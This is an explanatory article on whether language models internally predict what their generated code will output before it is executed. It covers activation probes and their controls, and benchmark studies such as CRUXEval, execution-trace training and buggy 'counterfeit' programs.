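# Whether language models internally predict the outputs of code they write before executing it

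## What would it mean for a model to foresee its code's result?

A language model is a neural network that takes in the text so far and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Many systems now connect language models to outside tools. A common one is an interpreter, a program that executes code in a language such as Python. The model writes a short program, the interpreter runs it, and the model reads the result. A coding agent is a language model that does this repeatedly, reading files, editing code and running commands.

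When a language model writes code and an interpreter runs it, the calculation happens outside the network, so researchers who inspect the model's internal activity can miss it. They may still find a trace of it if, before the code runs, the model represents the output it expects. That expectation might also be relevant to what the model intends.

### One exchange with an interpreter

Suppose a user gives the model four words and wants to know how many letters there are, in total, in the words that contain a "p". The model could answer directly. Instead it writes this script:

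```
words = ["pear", "fig", "plum", "apple"]
total = 0
for w in words:
    if "p" in w:
        total += len(w)
print(total)
```

The script adds four letters for "pear", skips "fig", adds four for "plum" and five for "apple", and prints 13. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, states that "The model never runs anything on its own." The model produces a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its input, in this case the script. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle for that company's models. Only some of the steps involve a forward pass, which is one run of the network over the text so far.

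| Step | Inside a forward pass? |
|---|---|
| The model opens a tool call and writes the script, token by token | Yes, one pass for each token |
| The model writes the token that completes the call | Yes |
| Surrounding software reads the call and starts the interpreter | No |
| The interpreter goes through the four words and prints 13 | No |
| Surrounding software adds "13" to the text | No |
| The model reads the longer text and writes its answer | Yes, in new passes |

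With some services, developers don't see the middle of this cycle. Anthropic runs the interpreter for its code-execution tool on its own servers. A developer usually sees the call and the result together, though the calculation still happens outside the neural network.

A test for foresight has to measure the model's internal state before the interpreter returns a result, either when the call is complete or earlier. Once a result such as "13" is in the text, finding 13 inside the model shows only that the model has processed it.

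### Activations, probes and AUC

At the start of a forward pass the network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The two models in Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, use 2,048 numbers per token. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, give the update as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

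h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ stands for the vectors after layer ℓ. The attention term (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, and adding it gives h′_ℓ. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) term then transforms each token's vector in h′_ℓ separately. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and token are called activations, or hidden states. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

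So when the model completes its call, there is a vector for the call's last token at every layer. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of errors in tool calls, describes one way to collect these vectors. Fast software generates the calls, a second copy of the model reads each prompt and finished call in a single pass, and the researchers store the final token's vector at every fifth layer. The vectors from this second reading can replace those from generation because a token's activations depend only on the text up to that token.

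The numbers in a vector aren't labeled, so researchers train a probe to find out whether they encode a given property. A probe is a small classifier that takes the vector h as input and predicts the property. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes a weighted sum, w·h + b, and turns it into a probability. Training adjusts only w and b, so the language model doesn't change. A researcher would need thousands of scripts like this one, with different word lists. They would run each script to learn its true output, then train the probe on some of the scripts and test it on the rest.

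The usual measure for yes-or-no properties is AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a model that operates websites and sometimes tries to use a button or search box that the page does not have. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted this error with an AUC of 0.80, before the model had written anything.

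AUC does not apply directly to a numeric output such as 13. A researcher can instead report how often a probe picks the right number, or how far it misses. AUC can be used if the problem is reduced to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the total exceeds ten, but predicting that answer is a much weaker form of foresight than predicting the number.

### Four different claims

Someone who says that a model foresees the output of the script may mean any of these:

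- The model can state the output. Shown the script and asked what it prints, the model answers 13.
- The output is decodable at the call. A probe can read 13 from the activations when the model completes the call.
- The model uses the expected output. If a researcher changed the represented 13 to another number, the model would go on to write something different.
- The model foresees only success or failure. Its activations separate scripts that will work from scripts that will not, and they hold no particular number.

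A correct answer to a direct question is weak evidence that the model had predicted the result when it made the call, because the question itself prompts the calculation. A model that answers 13 when asked may not have computed that number while it was writing the script for somebody else to run. The model may also use many forward passes to reach the answer. If it first writes "pear, 4; plum, 8; apple, 13", each running total becomes input to later passes, which can help considerably. On the short Python functions in *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 gave 63% of outputs correctly when it answered at once and 81% when it reasoned in writing first.

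The opposite mismatch is also possible. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a linear probe with the model's yes-or-no answer from the same forward pass, on prompts about which of two things causes the other. The activations can encode the causal direction even when the answer doesn't express it. Similarly, a model could encode 13 in a form that a probe can read and still give the wrong number when asked.

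A model needs far less information to predict whether its code will succeed or fail than to predict the value it will output. Silva and colleagues used probes to look for four yes-or-no properties of the code that an agent is editing: whether it parses, whether it passes its tests, whether it fails fewer tests than at the start, and whether it breaks a test that used to pass. A sense of difficulty might be enough to predict some of these, and it can be accurate without containing any part of the answer. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), probes on activations from before the model wrote anything predicted whether it would fail a task without a tool, with AUCs of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models.

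An expected value also doesn't show whether the code is right. If the user had wanted the number of words that contain a "p", the correct answer would be 3, but the script would still run without errors and print 13. To foresee that failure, a model has to represent what the task requires as well as what the code does.

Deciding to call a tool is also different from predicting its result. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) finds readable traces of tool decisions before any outside execution, but its monitors track whether a tool is needed and how risky the action is, not what the tool will return.

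### Why a probe needs controls

A probe is trained, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the activations encode. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) gives the hypothetical example of a probe that scores 87.8 and points out that nobody can call this high or low without a baseline. A probe can extract a good deal of information even from a network with random weights.

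The simplest comparison is to shuffle the labels. The researcher pairs each script with another script's output and trains a new probe, expecting it to fail. When Silva and colleagues did this, the AUC fell to 0.50. A probe that still did well would suggest a fault in the experiment, such as test cases that had leaked into the training data. But shuffling breaks every link between activations and labels, including accidental ones. A probe that used only the length of the word list would also drop to 0.50, so passing this control is weak evidence that the model foresees the result.

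In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) built a more demanding control. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. In their control task, each distinct word has the same random tag wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. They call the gap between the real score and the control score selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the larger one could have got most of its score by memorising. This is one reason researchers tend to prefer linear probes.

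The design suits properties of single words, as Belinkov notes, but what a script prints depends on the whole script. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, devised a control that fits programs better. They trained a small model to write programs that steer a robot around a grid, then probed the model's activations for the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. The activations might have held only a list of the commands so far, which the probe had learned to execute itself. To test this, they swapped the meanings of some commands, such as left and right, reran the programs under the new meanings and trained new probes on the old activations. If the activations held only a list, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones, but they did worse. The linear probe's combined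 accuracy fell from 63.2% to 57.3% with left and right exchanged, and to 53.1% under a more thorough scrambling.

A surface baseline measures how well the result can be predicted without the activations. Longer word lists tend to give larger totals, so a guess based on list length will beat chance, and a probe for the total has to do better than that guess. It also has to do better than a guess based on what the model has already written, because if the model wrote "this should print 13" before the call, the probe may simply be reading that text. Such baselines can be hard to beat. In Jin and Rinard's grid world, much stays the same from one command to the next, and a predictor that repeated the robot's true current state was right 83.9% of the time one command ahead and 75.6% two commands ahead. Their best probe scored 79.2% and 77.3%, so it beat the baseline only at two commands ahead,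 and by less than two points, although the baseline was given the exact current state.

Position in the text is another shortcut for a probe. If an agent's later edits pass their tests more often than its early ones, a probe can do well by detecting how far along the run is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) handles a similar problem by shuffling the real labels only among activations from the same position. This keeps any link between position and label but removes all others. All 50 of the study's main probes beat this control.

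### Decodable does not mean used

Even if a probe passes all of these checks and reads 13 at the end of the call, the model may not use that number. Researchers train the probe separately, after training the model, so its success shows only that the information is present.

The studies in Belinkov's review give mixed evidence on whether models use the properties that probes can decode. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a property didn't help with the task, and probes could still learn to predict it. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's activations and found that a property could be easy to decode even though removing it did little harm to the model's performance. But Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a model's activations, and this improved the model's performance on sentences that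 test subject-verb agreement.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses. They studied a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model. They split the model's activations into thousands of component features and removed some of them while the model answered True or False. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer reversed up to 27% of answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe reversed 6%, and removing random ones reversed 1%. These percentages come from one model giving one-word answers and will not carry over to code, but a probe can evidently rely on features that have little effect on the model's answers.

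Only interventions can provide evidence that a model uses the information a probe finds. Aghzal and colleagues pushed their web agent's activations along the direction a probe had found, which corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. This is good evidence that the direction influences behaviour, but much of the effect disappeared after a minor change to how the prompt listed the available actions. Barez and colleagues add that such an intervention may work through pathways other than the one the researcher has in mind, so its success does not explain the mechanism.

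A model can also use information related to a result without expecting that result. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of story writing, notes that signs of a future event may reflect anticipation or just information that helps with the current word. While the model writes `total += len(w)`, it plausibly keeps track of the word list and of the fact that the script adds up lengths. A probe could combine the two to predict a number in the low teens, even if the model had never combined them itself.

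For the script, a direct test of whether the model uses the represented 13 would be to change it to, say, 20 while the model is still finishing the call. This may have little effect because the interpreter is about to supply the correct number. Any effect should appear in what the model writes before the result arrives, such as a comment or a check on the total, or in how it reacts when the interpreter returns 13.

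## How well can models say what a program will output?

In the task researchers call output prediction, a model sees a program and an input and must state what the program will return or print, without using an interpreter. If a model usually gets the output of a short script wrong when asked, it is less likely to have predicted that output while writing the script. It therefore helps to know how often models succeed at this task before looking for an output such as 13 in their activations.

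Models score considerably higher when they reason in writing before predicting a program's output. An agent that ends its tool call right after the last line of its script hasn't reasoned in writing about the result, so scores for immediate answers are a better guide to what its activations might hold at that point. The headline figures usually come from models that reason in writing first.

### CRUXEval

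CRUXEval, the test behind the GPT-4 scores in the previous section, consists of 800 short Python functions, each with one input and the matching output. Gu and colleagues had another language model, Code Llama 34B, write the functions. In each prompt, they named a built-in Python operation on strings, dictionaries or lists and asked for a function that uses it, plus five test inputs. Prompts covering 69 operations produced 102,000 functions. The researchers ran these on the test inputs and got 489,306 input-output pairs.

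Most of these were unsuitable. The researchers wanted problems that a good programmer could solve in about a minute without taking notes, so they kept only functions of 75 to 300 characters that finish within two seconds, import nothing and always give the same result. They excluded anything with decimal arithmetic and allowed whole-number arithmetic only if one of the numbers was 3 or less. They then drew 800 functions at random from those that remained, each 3 to 13 lines long.

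The functions are used in two tasks. In output prediction, the model gets a function and an input and must give the output. In input prediction, it gets the function and the output and must find any input that produces that output. Software scores each answer by putting it into a test statement and running the function, so an answer in an unusual format can still pass. The score, pass@1, is the share of single attempts that pass. Choosing the functions at random adds noise of about 1.5 percentage points to each score, so small differences between models mean little.

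Here is one of the functions, with its names changed:

```
def extend(values):
    size = len(values)
    for i in range(-size+1, 0):
        values.append(values[i])
    return values
```

The input is the list [2, 6, 1, 3, 1]. It has five numbers, so i takes the values −4, −3, −2 and −1. Python counts negative positions from the end of a list, and each step adds a number to the end, so the positions shift as the loop runs:

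| i | List before the step | Number at position i, which the step appends |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1 | 6 |
| −3 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6 | 3 |
| −2 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3 | 6 |
| −1 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6 | 6 |

The function returns [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6]. GPT-4 answered [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1], which would be correct if the loop copied the last four numbers of the original list. The answer has the right length and its first six numbers are correct, but it doesn't account for the list growing while the loop reads it.

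### Scores from 2024 to 2026

When Gu and colleagues published the test in 2024, the best open models got 44% of outputs right without written reasoning, well below GPT-4. Written reasoning raised GPT-4's score to 81%, but the model still failed all ten attempts on 54 of the functions. Some of these functions look simple. One returns "Half Life" only for numbers between 0 and 1,000, and GPT-4 gave that answer for 6,173.

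Training can make a model better at writing code without making it significantly better at predicting what code will do. WizardCoder 34B is Code Llama 34B with further training on data from stronger models. That training raised the score on HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, from 53.7% to 73.2%, but WizardCoder did not do significantly better than Code Llama on CRUXEval, which tests prediction.

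Scores have since risen. In 2025, Code World Model, an open 32-billion-parameter model from Meta, reached 94.3% on the output task with written reasoning. Smaller models have improved too. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models on tens of millions of step-by-step explanations of real program runs. The 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 37.5% to 68.0%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 48.5% to 75.5%.

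Small models without such training are much less accurate when they answer immediately. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of how code reasoning develops across a model's layers, reports results on 200 of the CRUXEval functions for three older models with about 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek-Coder scored 45.5%, CodeLlama 36.5% and Llama 2 17.5%. The study also compares two models with half a billion parameters and attributes a good part of the gap between their scores to how they format their answers, so a low score can understate what a model has computed.

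To measure how well a model predicts a program's output, researchers must prevent it from running the code. In a pilot run for *Codoku* (2026), a paper that proposes harder reasoning puzzles for agents, an agent built on the model GLM 5.2 solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks, each within five minutes. This result is not evidence of prediction, because the agent could run the functions.

CRUXEval's functions are also much simpler than most working code. In *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025), Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues compared programs from CRUXEval and similar tests with functions from popular Python projects. They sorted the problems into a simpler and a more complex group using nine measures, such as how deeply loops and conditions are nested and how often a function calls outside libraries. The programs from earlier tests mostly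 fell into the simpler group. Across ten models, output prediction accuracy was about 36% lower in the more complex group. The models had the most trouble with nested code, and the functions they got wrong tended to involve longer chains of calls to other functions.

Some successors to CRUXEval include questions about what happens while a program runs. In REval, a model has to predict which line runs next, whether a given line runs at all, what value a variable holds partway through, and the final output. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one of REval's scores penalises right answers that follow a wrong answer to an earlier question about the same program. This helps to distinguish models that follow the program's execution from those that guess well.

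### Longer runs and intermediate values

The most demanding recent test of this kind, *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, October 2026), uses 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Of these programs, 318 are solutions to hard programming-contest problems from a collection called LiveCodeBench, 22 come from another contest collection, and 30 are textbook algorithms. The remaining program is a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs, which accounts for 30 cases, each with a different input.

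Each case gives rise to four tasks. Two of them use the same program with a shorter and a longer run, and the model has to give the final output. For the other two, the researchers added code that stops the long run at a checkpoint and prints a few variables, either partway through a loop or just after it. One of the contest programs reads a string of 0s and 1s, computes a number at each character and adds it to a running total called `ans`:

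| Task | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final output, short run | 00110 | 9 |
| Final output, long run | "01" repeated 501 times | 251502 |
| State inside the loop, after 501 characters | "01" repeated 501 times | ans 63250, cnt1 500, dp1 500 |
| State after the loop | "01" repeated 501 times | ans 251502, cnt1 2, dp1 2 |

The researchers tested four models without tools or code execution. They ran three of them with reasoning set to high and with it off, and GLM-5.3 only on high, for a total of seven settings. Each model gave one answer per task in a fresh session. The researchers received 11,151 of the 11,200 planned answers. The percentages below exclude the missing answers, nearly all of which were from GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning off. Counting them as wrong would lower its scores by less than a percentage point.

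| Model and reasoning setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
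| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Models are much more accurate with reasoning on. Across all four tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol got 74.8% right with high reasoning and 25.2% with reasoning off. DeepSeek's score fell from 63.8% to 8.6%, and Qwen's from 39.4% to 6.3%. With reasoning off, the DeepSeek and Qwen models almost never gave the right intermediate values.

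To turn reasoning "off", the researchers selected an option with no reasoning for DeepSeek and Qwen. For GPT-5.6 Sol they selected the provider's minimal-reasoning option, and they had no token counts to show whether the model still did some hidden reasoning. The 46.2% figure may therefore overestimate how often GPT-5.6 Sol can give the output of a short run with no intermediate steps. Visible working was probably rare, because the prompt called for a JSON object (a standard text format for data) with one field for the exact output, and any working written outside it should have broken the format. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the format in only 55 of 1,553 responses, Qwen in 46 of 1,600 and DeepSeek in 154 of 1,600.

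Each model's answers for a short and a long run of the same Python program can be compared as a pair. In 528 of 2,397 such pairs, the model was right on the short run and wrong on the long one, and in 147 the reverse happened, so accuracy was 15.9 percentage points lower on the long runs. Most of this drop came from the four settings with high reasoning, which had 339 of the losses and 26 of the gains, a net loss of 22.8 points. The three settings with reasoning off had 189 losses and 121 gains, a net loss of 6.6 points. These settings had fewer correct answers to lose, and some of those may have been easy guesses, such as for programs that print "Yes" or "No".

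Chen and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that longer runs cause the errors. Changing the input can also send the program down different branches, produce larger numbers and require a longer answer, and they built no inputs that change only the number of times a loop repeats. After they adjusted for the type of task, the model setting, the source of the program and the peak amount of data it held, doubling the length of a run was associated with about 5% higher odds of an error (95% interval −1% to +11%), which is compatible with no effect. The number of branches in a program had no consistent link with errors.

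GPT-5.6 Sol correctly gave the final output of long runs more often than the state after the loop, even though in the contest example the output is one of the variables in that state. The state tasks are harder in ways that have little to do with running the program. The model has to follow the extra checkpoint code and get every variable right.

But a model can reach an output without working through the intermediate values. In the contest example, each 1 in the long input adds 2 to the total, and the 0s add 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,000. The result is 501 × 2 + (0 + 2 + ... + 1,000) = 1,002 + 250,500 = 251,502. A model that uses this pattern could skip nearly all of the 1,002 steps. Chen and colleagues note that, in general, accuracy can't distinguish a model that simulates the program from one that uses a formula or recognises a familiar algorithm. Someone probing a model's activations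 for the program's intermediate values could therefore find none, even though the model will give the right output.

A model that knows a shortcut can still get the output wrong. In a small pilot, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a true statement about how each of 12 difficult programs behaves, such as a rule that relates one step to the next. Its score rose from 24 to 26 out of 36 when it gave only the output, and stayed at 24 when it also wrote an explanation. In some explanations, the model stated the rule correctly but then made an arithmetic error or miscopied a value.

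Models are still far from replacing an interpreter. Of the 120 tasks based on the NetworkX routine, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning solved 6, and the other six settings solved none.

### Training on execution traces

Code World Model, the Meta model that reached 94.3% on CRUXEval, owes part of its ability to unusual training data. Language models learn about code mainly by predicting its text, which seldom shows what programs do when they run. *CWM* (2025), by Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, reports that the model was also trained on execution traces, which are step-by-step records of real runs. The traces came from more than 120 million Python functions, from solutions to contest problems and from the tests of real software projects.

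To make a trace, the team ran a function on an automatically generated input and recorded its local variables before each line. The training text begins with the source code, then alternates between the values of the variables and the line that is about to run. Two dots stand for a value that has not changed since the previous step. If the letter-counting script from the previous section were the body of a function, its trace would begin roughly like this:

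```
words: ["pear", "fig", "plum", "apple"]   | total = 0
words: ..   total: 0                      | for w in words:
words: ..   total: ..   w: "pear"         | if "p" in w:
words: ..   total: ..   w: ..             | total += len(w)
words: ..   total: 4    w: ..             | for w in words:
words: ..   total: ..   w: "fig"          | if "p" in w:
```

The model learns from such examples to predict which line runs next and what that line does to the variables. It can then write a trace for a new program, one token at a time, and take the result from the end of the trace.

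The team tested several ways of getting an answer on CRUXEval's output task:

| How the model answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Immediately, after seeing a few solved examples | 66.6% |
| Immediately, in the trace format | 58.1% |
| After writing a full trace | 87.7% |
| After written reasoning in ordinary language | 94.3% |

For the second of these, the researchers replaced the marker that introduces the next line of the trace with the one that introduces the return value, so the model jumps from the function call directly to its result. This method is the closest of the four to predicting a result at the moment of a tool call, and it has the lowest score. The model had learned to write accurate traces, with about 97% of the recorded states exactly right, but this had not made it equally good at predicting the result without the intermediate steps.

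Accuracy on immediate answers varies with the set-up. *CWM* also reports 83.4% for the same model with its reasoning mode off, in a separate evaluation where the model always chose its most probable next token. Any single figure for "direct" accuracy should therefore come with a description of the prompt and settings.

Writing out the full trace produces a good answer in fewer tokens than ordinary reasoning, averaging 497 against 1,164. It was also more accurate earlier in training, at 87.3% against 83.3%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct solutions to practice problems, then raised the score with ordinary reasoning by 11 points and left the score with traces almost unchanged.

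Without reasoning first, a model may find it no easier to say whether a program will finish than to say what it will output. The team collected 230 Python programs, half of which always finish and half of which can run forever. The model had to say which kind each program was and, if it could run forever, give an input that makes it do so. Always answering that the program finishes would score 50%. Code World Model scored 37% when it answered directly and 94% with reasoning. Qwen3-32B, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 49% and 94%.

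To find out what the traces contributed, the researchers trained smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on different mixtures of data. Adding traces to a mixture that already included proposed code changes from GitHub raised accuracy on CRUXEval outputs from 44.6% to 73.9%. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which an agent has to fix real problems in software projects, barely changed, going from 18.6% without the traces to 18.4% with them. Adding records of agents at work raised that score to 22.1%.

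WizardCoder had shown the reverse, improving at writing code but not at predicting its output. Together, the two results suggest that writing code and predicting what it will do are partly separate abilities, so an agent that writes good scripts may not have predicted their outputs. A model can still use one ability to help the other. Maimon and colleagues improved results on contest problems by having models predict the outputs of their own candidate solutions.

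### Where the traces go wrong

Errors are easier to study in a written trace than in an immediate answer because readers can check each step. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, had Meta's model trace all 800 CRUXEval functions. The model got 85.0% of the outputs right and 14.2% wrong. On the remaining 0.8%, it reached the 8,000-token limit before finishing, mostly because loops made the trace too long.

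Text strings made up 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of the errors. The imbalance was greater on HumanEval functions, where strings made up 17% of the outputs and 44% of the errors. The errors often involved simple operations, such as removing characters from the end of a string or splitting it at a separator.

Rahmani's explanation is that the model processes text as tokens rather than characters, and the same characters can be split into different tokens depending on the surrounding text. Suppose a program has to split the string "a-.-.b" at the last occurrence of "-.". On its own, the separator "-." is a single token, but the longer string is split into the tokens "a", "-", ".-", "." and "b". Although the string contains the separator twice, none of these tokens is "-.", so the model can't find it by matching tokens. It has to use the spelling of each token to reconstruct the sequence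 of characters.

To test whether strings are the problem, Rahmani had the model evaluate nested functions with no loops or conditions. With numbers, lists, sets and other non-string types, it got all 70 programs right at a depth of five functions. For strings, Rahmani first selected 15 functions that the model handled well individually, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. Accuracy fell to 75% for two nested functions, 58% for three, 39% for four and 25% for five. If each function failed independently and as often as it did alone, accuracy for five should still have been about 79%. The errors must therefore have some other source. The changing tokens are a plausible one, since each operation produces a new string that the model splits into tokens differently.

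The test does not prove this. The string functions differed from the rest, so they may have been harder to combine for other reasons, and the test included only ten programs for each of the other types. A more direct test would compare models that differ only in how they divide text.

Some errors occur because a trace records the variables only once per line, so when a line contains several operations, the model has to work out the intermediate results without writing them down. Rahmani rewrote the programs the model had gotten wrong so that the trace showed more of these results, and accuracy on CRUXEval rose from 85.0% to 90.4%.

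In very long traces, the model tends to lose track of which line comes next. Rahmani used programs that only shuffle the values of five variables, up to 128 times in a row. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles, but the model rarely made a mistake in applying a shuffle. When it failed, it had usually written down the wrong next line, even though it could see the program, and that made every later value wrong. When Rahmani inserted the correct line at each step, the model gave the right final values 90% of the time after 128 shuffles. It could do this because the trace restates all five values after every shuffle, so the model only needs the most recent ones.

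## Can they predict the output of their own code?

The functions in CRUXEval have no stated purpose, so the only way to find their output is to work through the code. But when a model has just written a script, the user's request is still in the text, and the model chose the loop and variable names to satisfy it. If someone then asks what the script prints, the model can follow the code or solve the user's problem directly, and both methods give the same answer when the code is correct.

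They differ when the code has a bug. Suppose the model had written the letter-counting script with positions in the list instead of the words themselves:

```
words = ["pear", "fig", "plum", "apple"]
total = 0
for i in range(len(words) - 1):
    if "p" in words[i]:
        total += len(words[i])
print(total)
```

This is an off-by-one error. Python's `range` already stops before the number in its brackets, so `range(3)` gives positions 0, 1 and 2. The loop never reaches "apple", so the script adds four letters for "pear" and four for "plum" and prints 8. The user wanted 13, so a model that answers 13 has reported the intended output instead of the actual one.

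Only faulty programs can show whether a model predicts an output by tracing its code or by assuming the code does what it was meant to do. If most of its scripts are correct, the model could score well using only the second method.

### The Counterfeit Conundrum

Gu, who also led CRUXEval, took up this problem with another team in *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li et al., 2024). They studied programs that are wrong but look right, which they call counterfeits. They had three families of open models (CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder) write many solutions to each problem, then kept the wrong ones that passed a weak check. For HumanEval, a counterfeit had to pass at least 10% of an extended set of tests. For problems from the interview-practice site LeetCode, it had to return a wrong answer without crashing or timing out. The final sets contained five correct programs and five counterfeits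 for each problem.

The first task was to judge whether a program met its written specification. CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were biased towards calling counterfeits correct. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time and did not show that bias.

In the second task, the models had to predict a program's output. The researchers removed the problem statement and told the models to give the actual output even if the function was wrong. A counterfeit gives the right answer on some inputs, so the researchers scored those separately from the inputs where it fails. The models did far worse on the latter. All the models except GPT-4 often gave the output a correct program would have produced, in some cases more often than the actual output.

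GPT-4 made this mistake less often, but its written reasoning shows how it happens. One counterfeit, `correct_bracketing`, was meant to check that brackets match. Its first test returns False for any string that contains ")", so it returns False for "()". GPT-4 noted the ")" but reasoned that the test did not apply yet because the ")" comes after a "(". Another counterfeit, `sort_even`, drops the last item of a three-item list because Python's `zip` stops at the end of the shorter of two lists. GPT-4 stated that rule correctly and still gave the full list. GPT-4 was not shown the problem statement, but the function's name still suggested its purpose.

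In the third task, the researchers told a model that its program was wrong, without saying which test had failed, and asked it to fix the program. In most settings this worked less often than having the model write a new one. Even in the most favourable setting, DeepSeek-Coder 33B on HumanEval, repair did better on only 35 of 81 problems.

Gu and colleagues found that the open models had about as much trouble with each other's counterfeits as with their own. They found no evidence that a model is especially bad at spotting its own mistakes, as it might be if whatever led it to write a bug also made the bug look right.

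That comparison presented each program in a fresh prompt, as if someone else had written it, so it doesn't show how well models predict the output of code they have just written. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), which isn't specific to code, compares errors in a model's own output with the same errors presented as coming from outside. Models corrected many of the outside errors but missed them in their own output, which is the situation of a model that has just written a script. The gap between the two, called a blind spot in the study, averaged 64.5% and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

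### What pulls predictions towards the intended output

Names and comments affect how well models predict a program's output. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) altered programs from CRUXEval and LeetCode without changing what they compute, and tested 17 models on predicting the output without written reasoning. Adding false comments lowered accuracy by an average of 13.5 percentage points, and adding plausible but wrong hints about the program's behaviour lowered it by 11.1. Replacing names with placeholders lowered accuracy by 8.2 points on the LeetCode solutions, where the function names are informative, but by only 2.4 on CRUXEval, where they aren't. The three models trained to reason at length lost less accuracy under most of these changes.

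*Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to a bug in a model's own code. GPT-4o wrote 112 common list functions, such as searches and sorts. Software then made one small change to each function, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and kept only changes that altered the output. The models reasoned in writing before predicting the output. The last column shows how often they gave the original function's output when shown the changed function, excluding functions that return True or False.

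| Model | Original function: correct | Changed function: correct | Changed function: gave the original's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 91.7% | 37.3% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 80.1% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 0.6% |
| o3-mini | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

Yang and colleagues also tested programs assembled at random from list operations, which have no familiar purpose. Changing those programs made almost no difference to accuracy, and the models seldom gave the output of the other version. So the older models' errors seem to come from recognising what a function usually does. The newest models in the test, which reason at length, hardly made these errors on the short functions. Only GPT-4o's row involves a model's own code, and even there software inserted the bug.

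Newer models still have trouble with longer programs. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 832 real bugs from Java projects, along with the tests that expose them. Each model predicted which lines of the faulty code those tests would run, wrote a fix, and predicted which lines of its fixed version would run. The scores below are F1 scores, which penalise both missing lines and wrongly included ones; a perfect score is 1.

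| Model | Given code, fix later passed | Given code, fix later failed | Own fix, passed | Own fix, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.872 | 0.753 | 0.707 | 0.482 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.866 | 0.767 | 0.922 | 0.757 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.751 | 0.714 | 0.779 | 0.697 |

All three models predicted the behaviour of their own fixes less well when the fixes were wrong. Some of the drop is due to difficulty, because a bug that is hard to fix is probably in code that is hard to follow, and the models' scores on the given code fall too. But the drop is about 1.7 to 2.2 times as large for their own fixes, as one would expect if a model partly describes the fix it meant to write. The study can't show this directly, because it measures which lines run, not what the program outputs.

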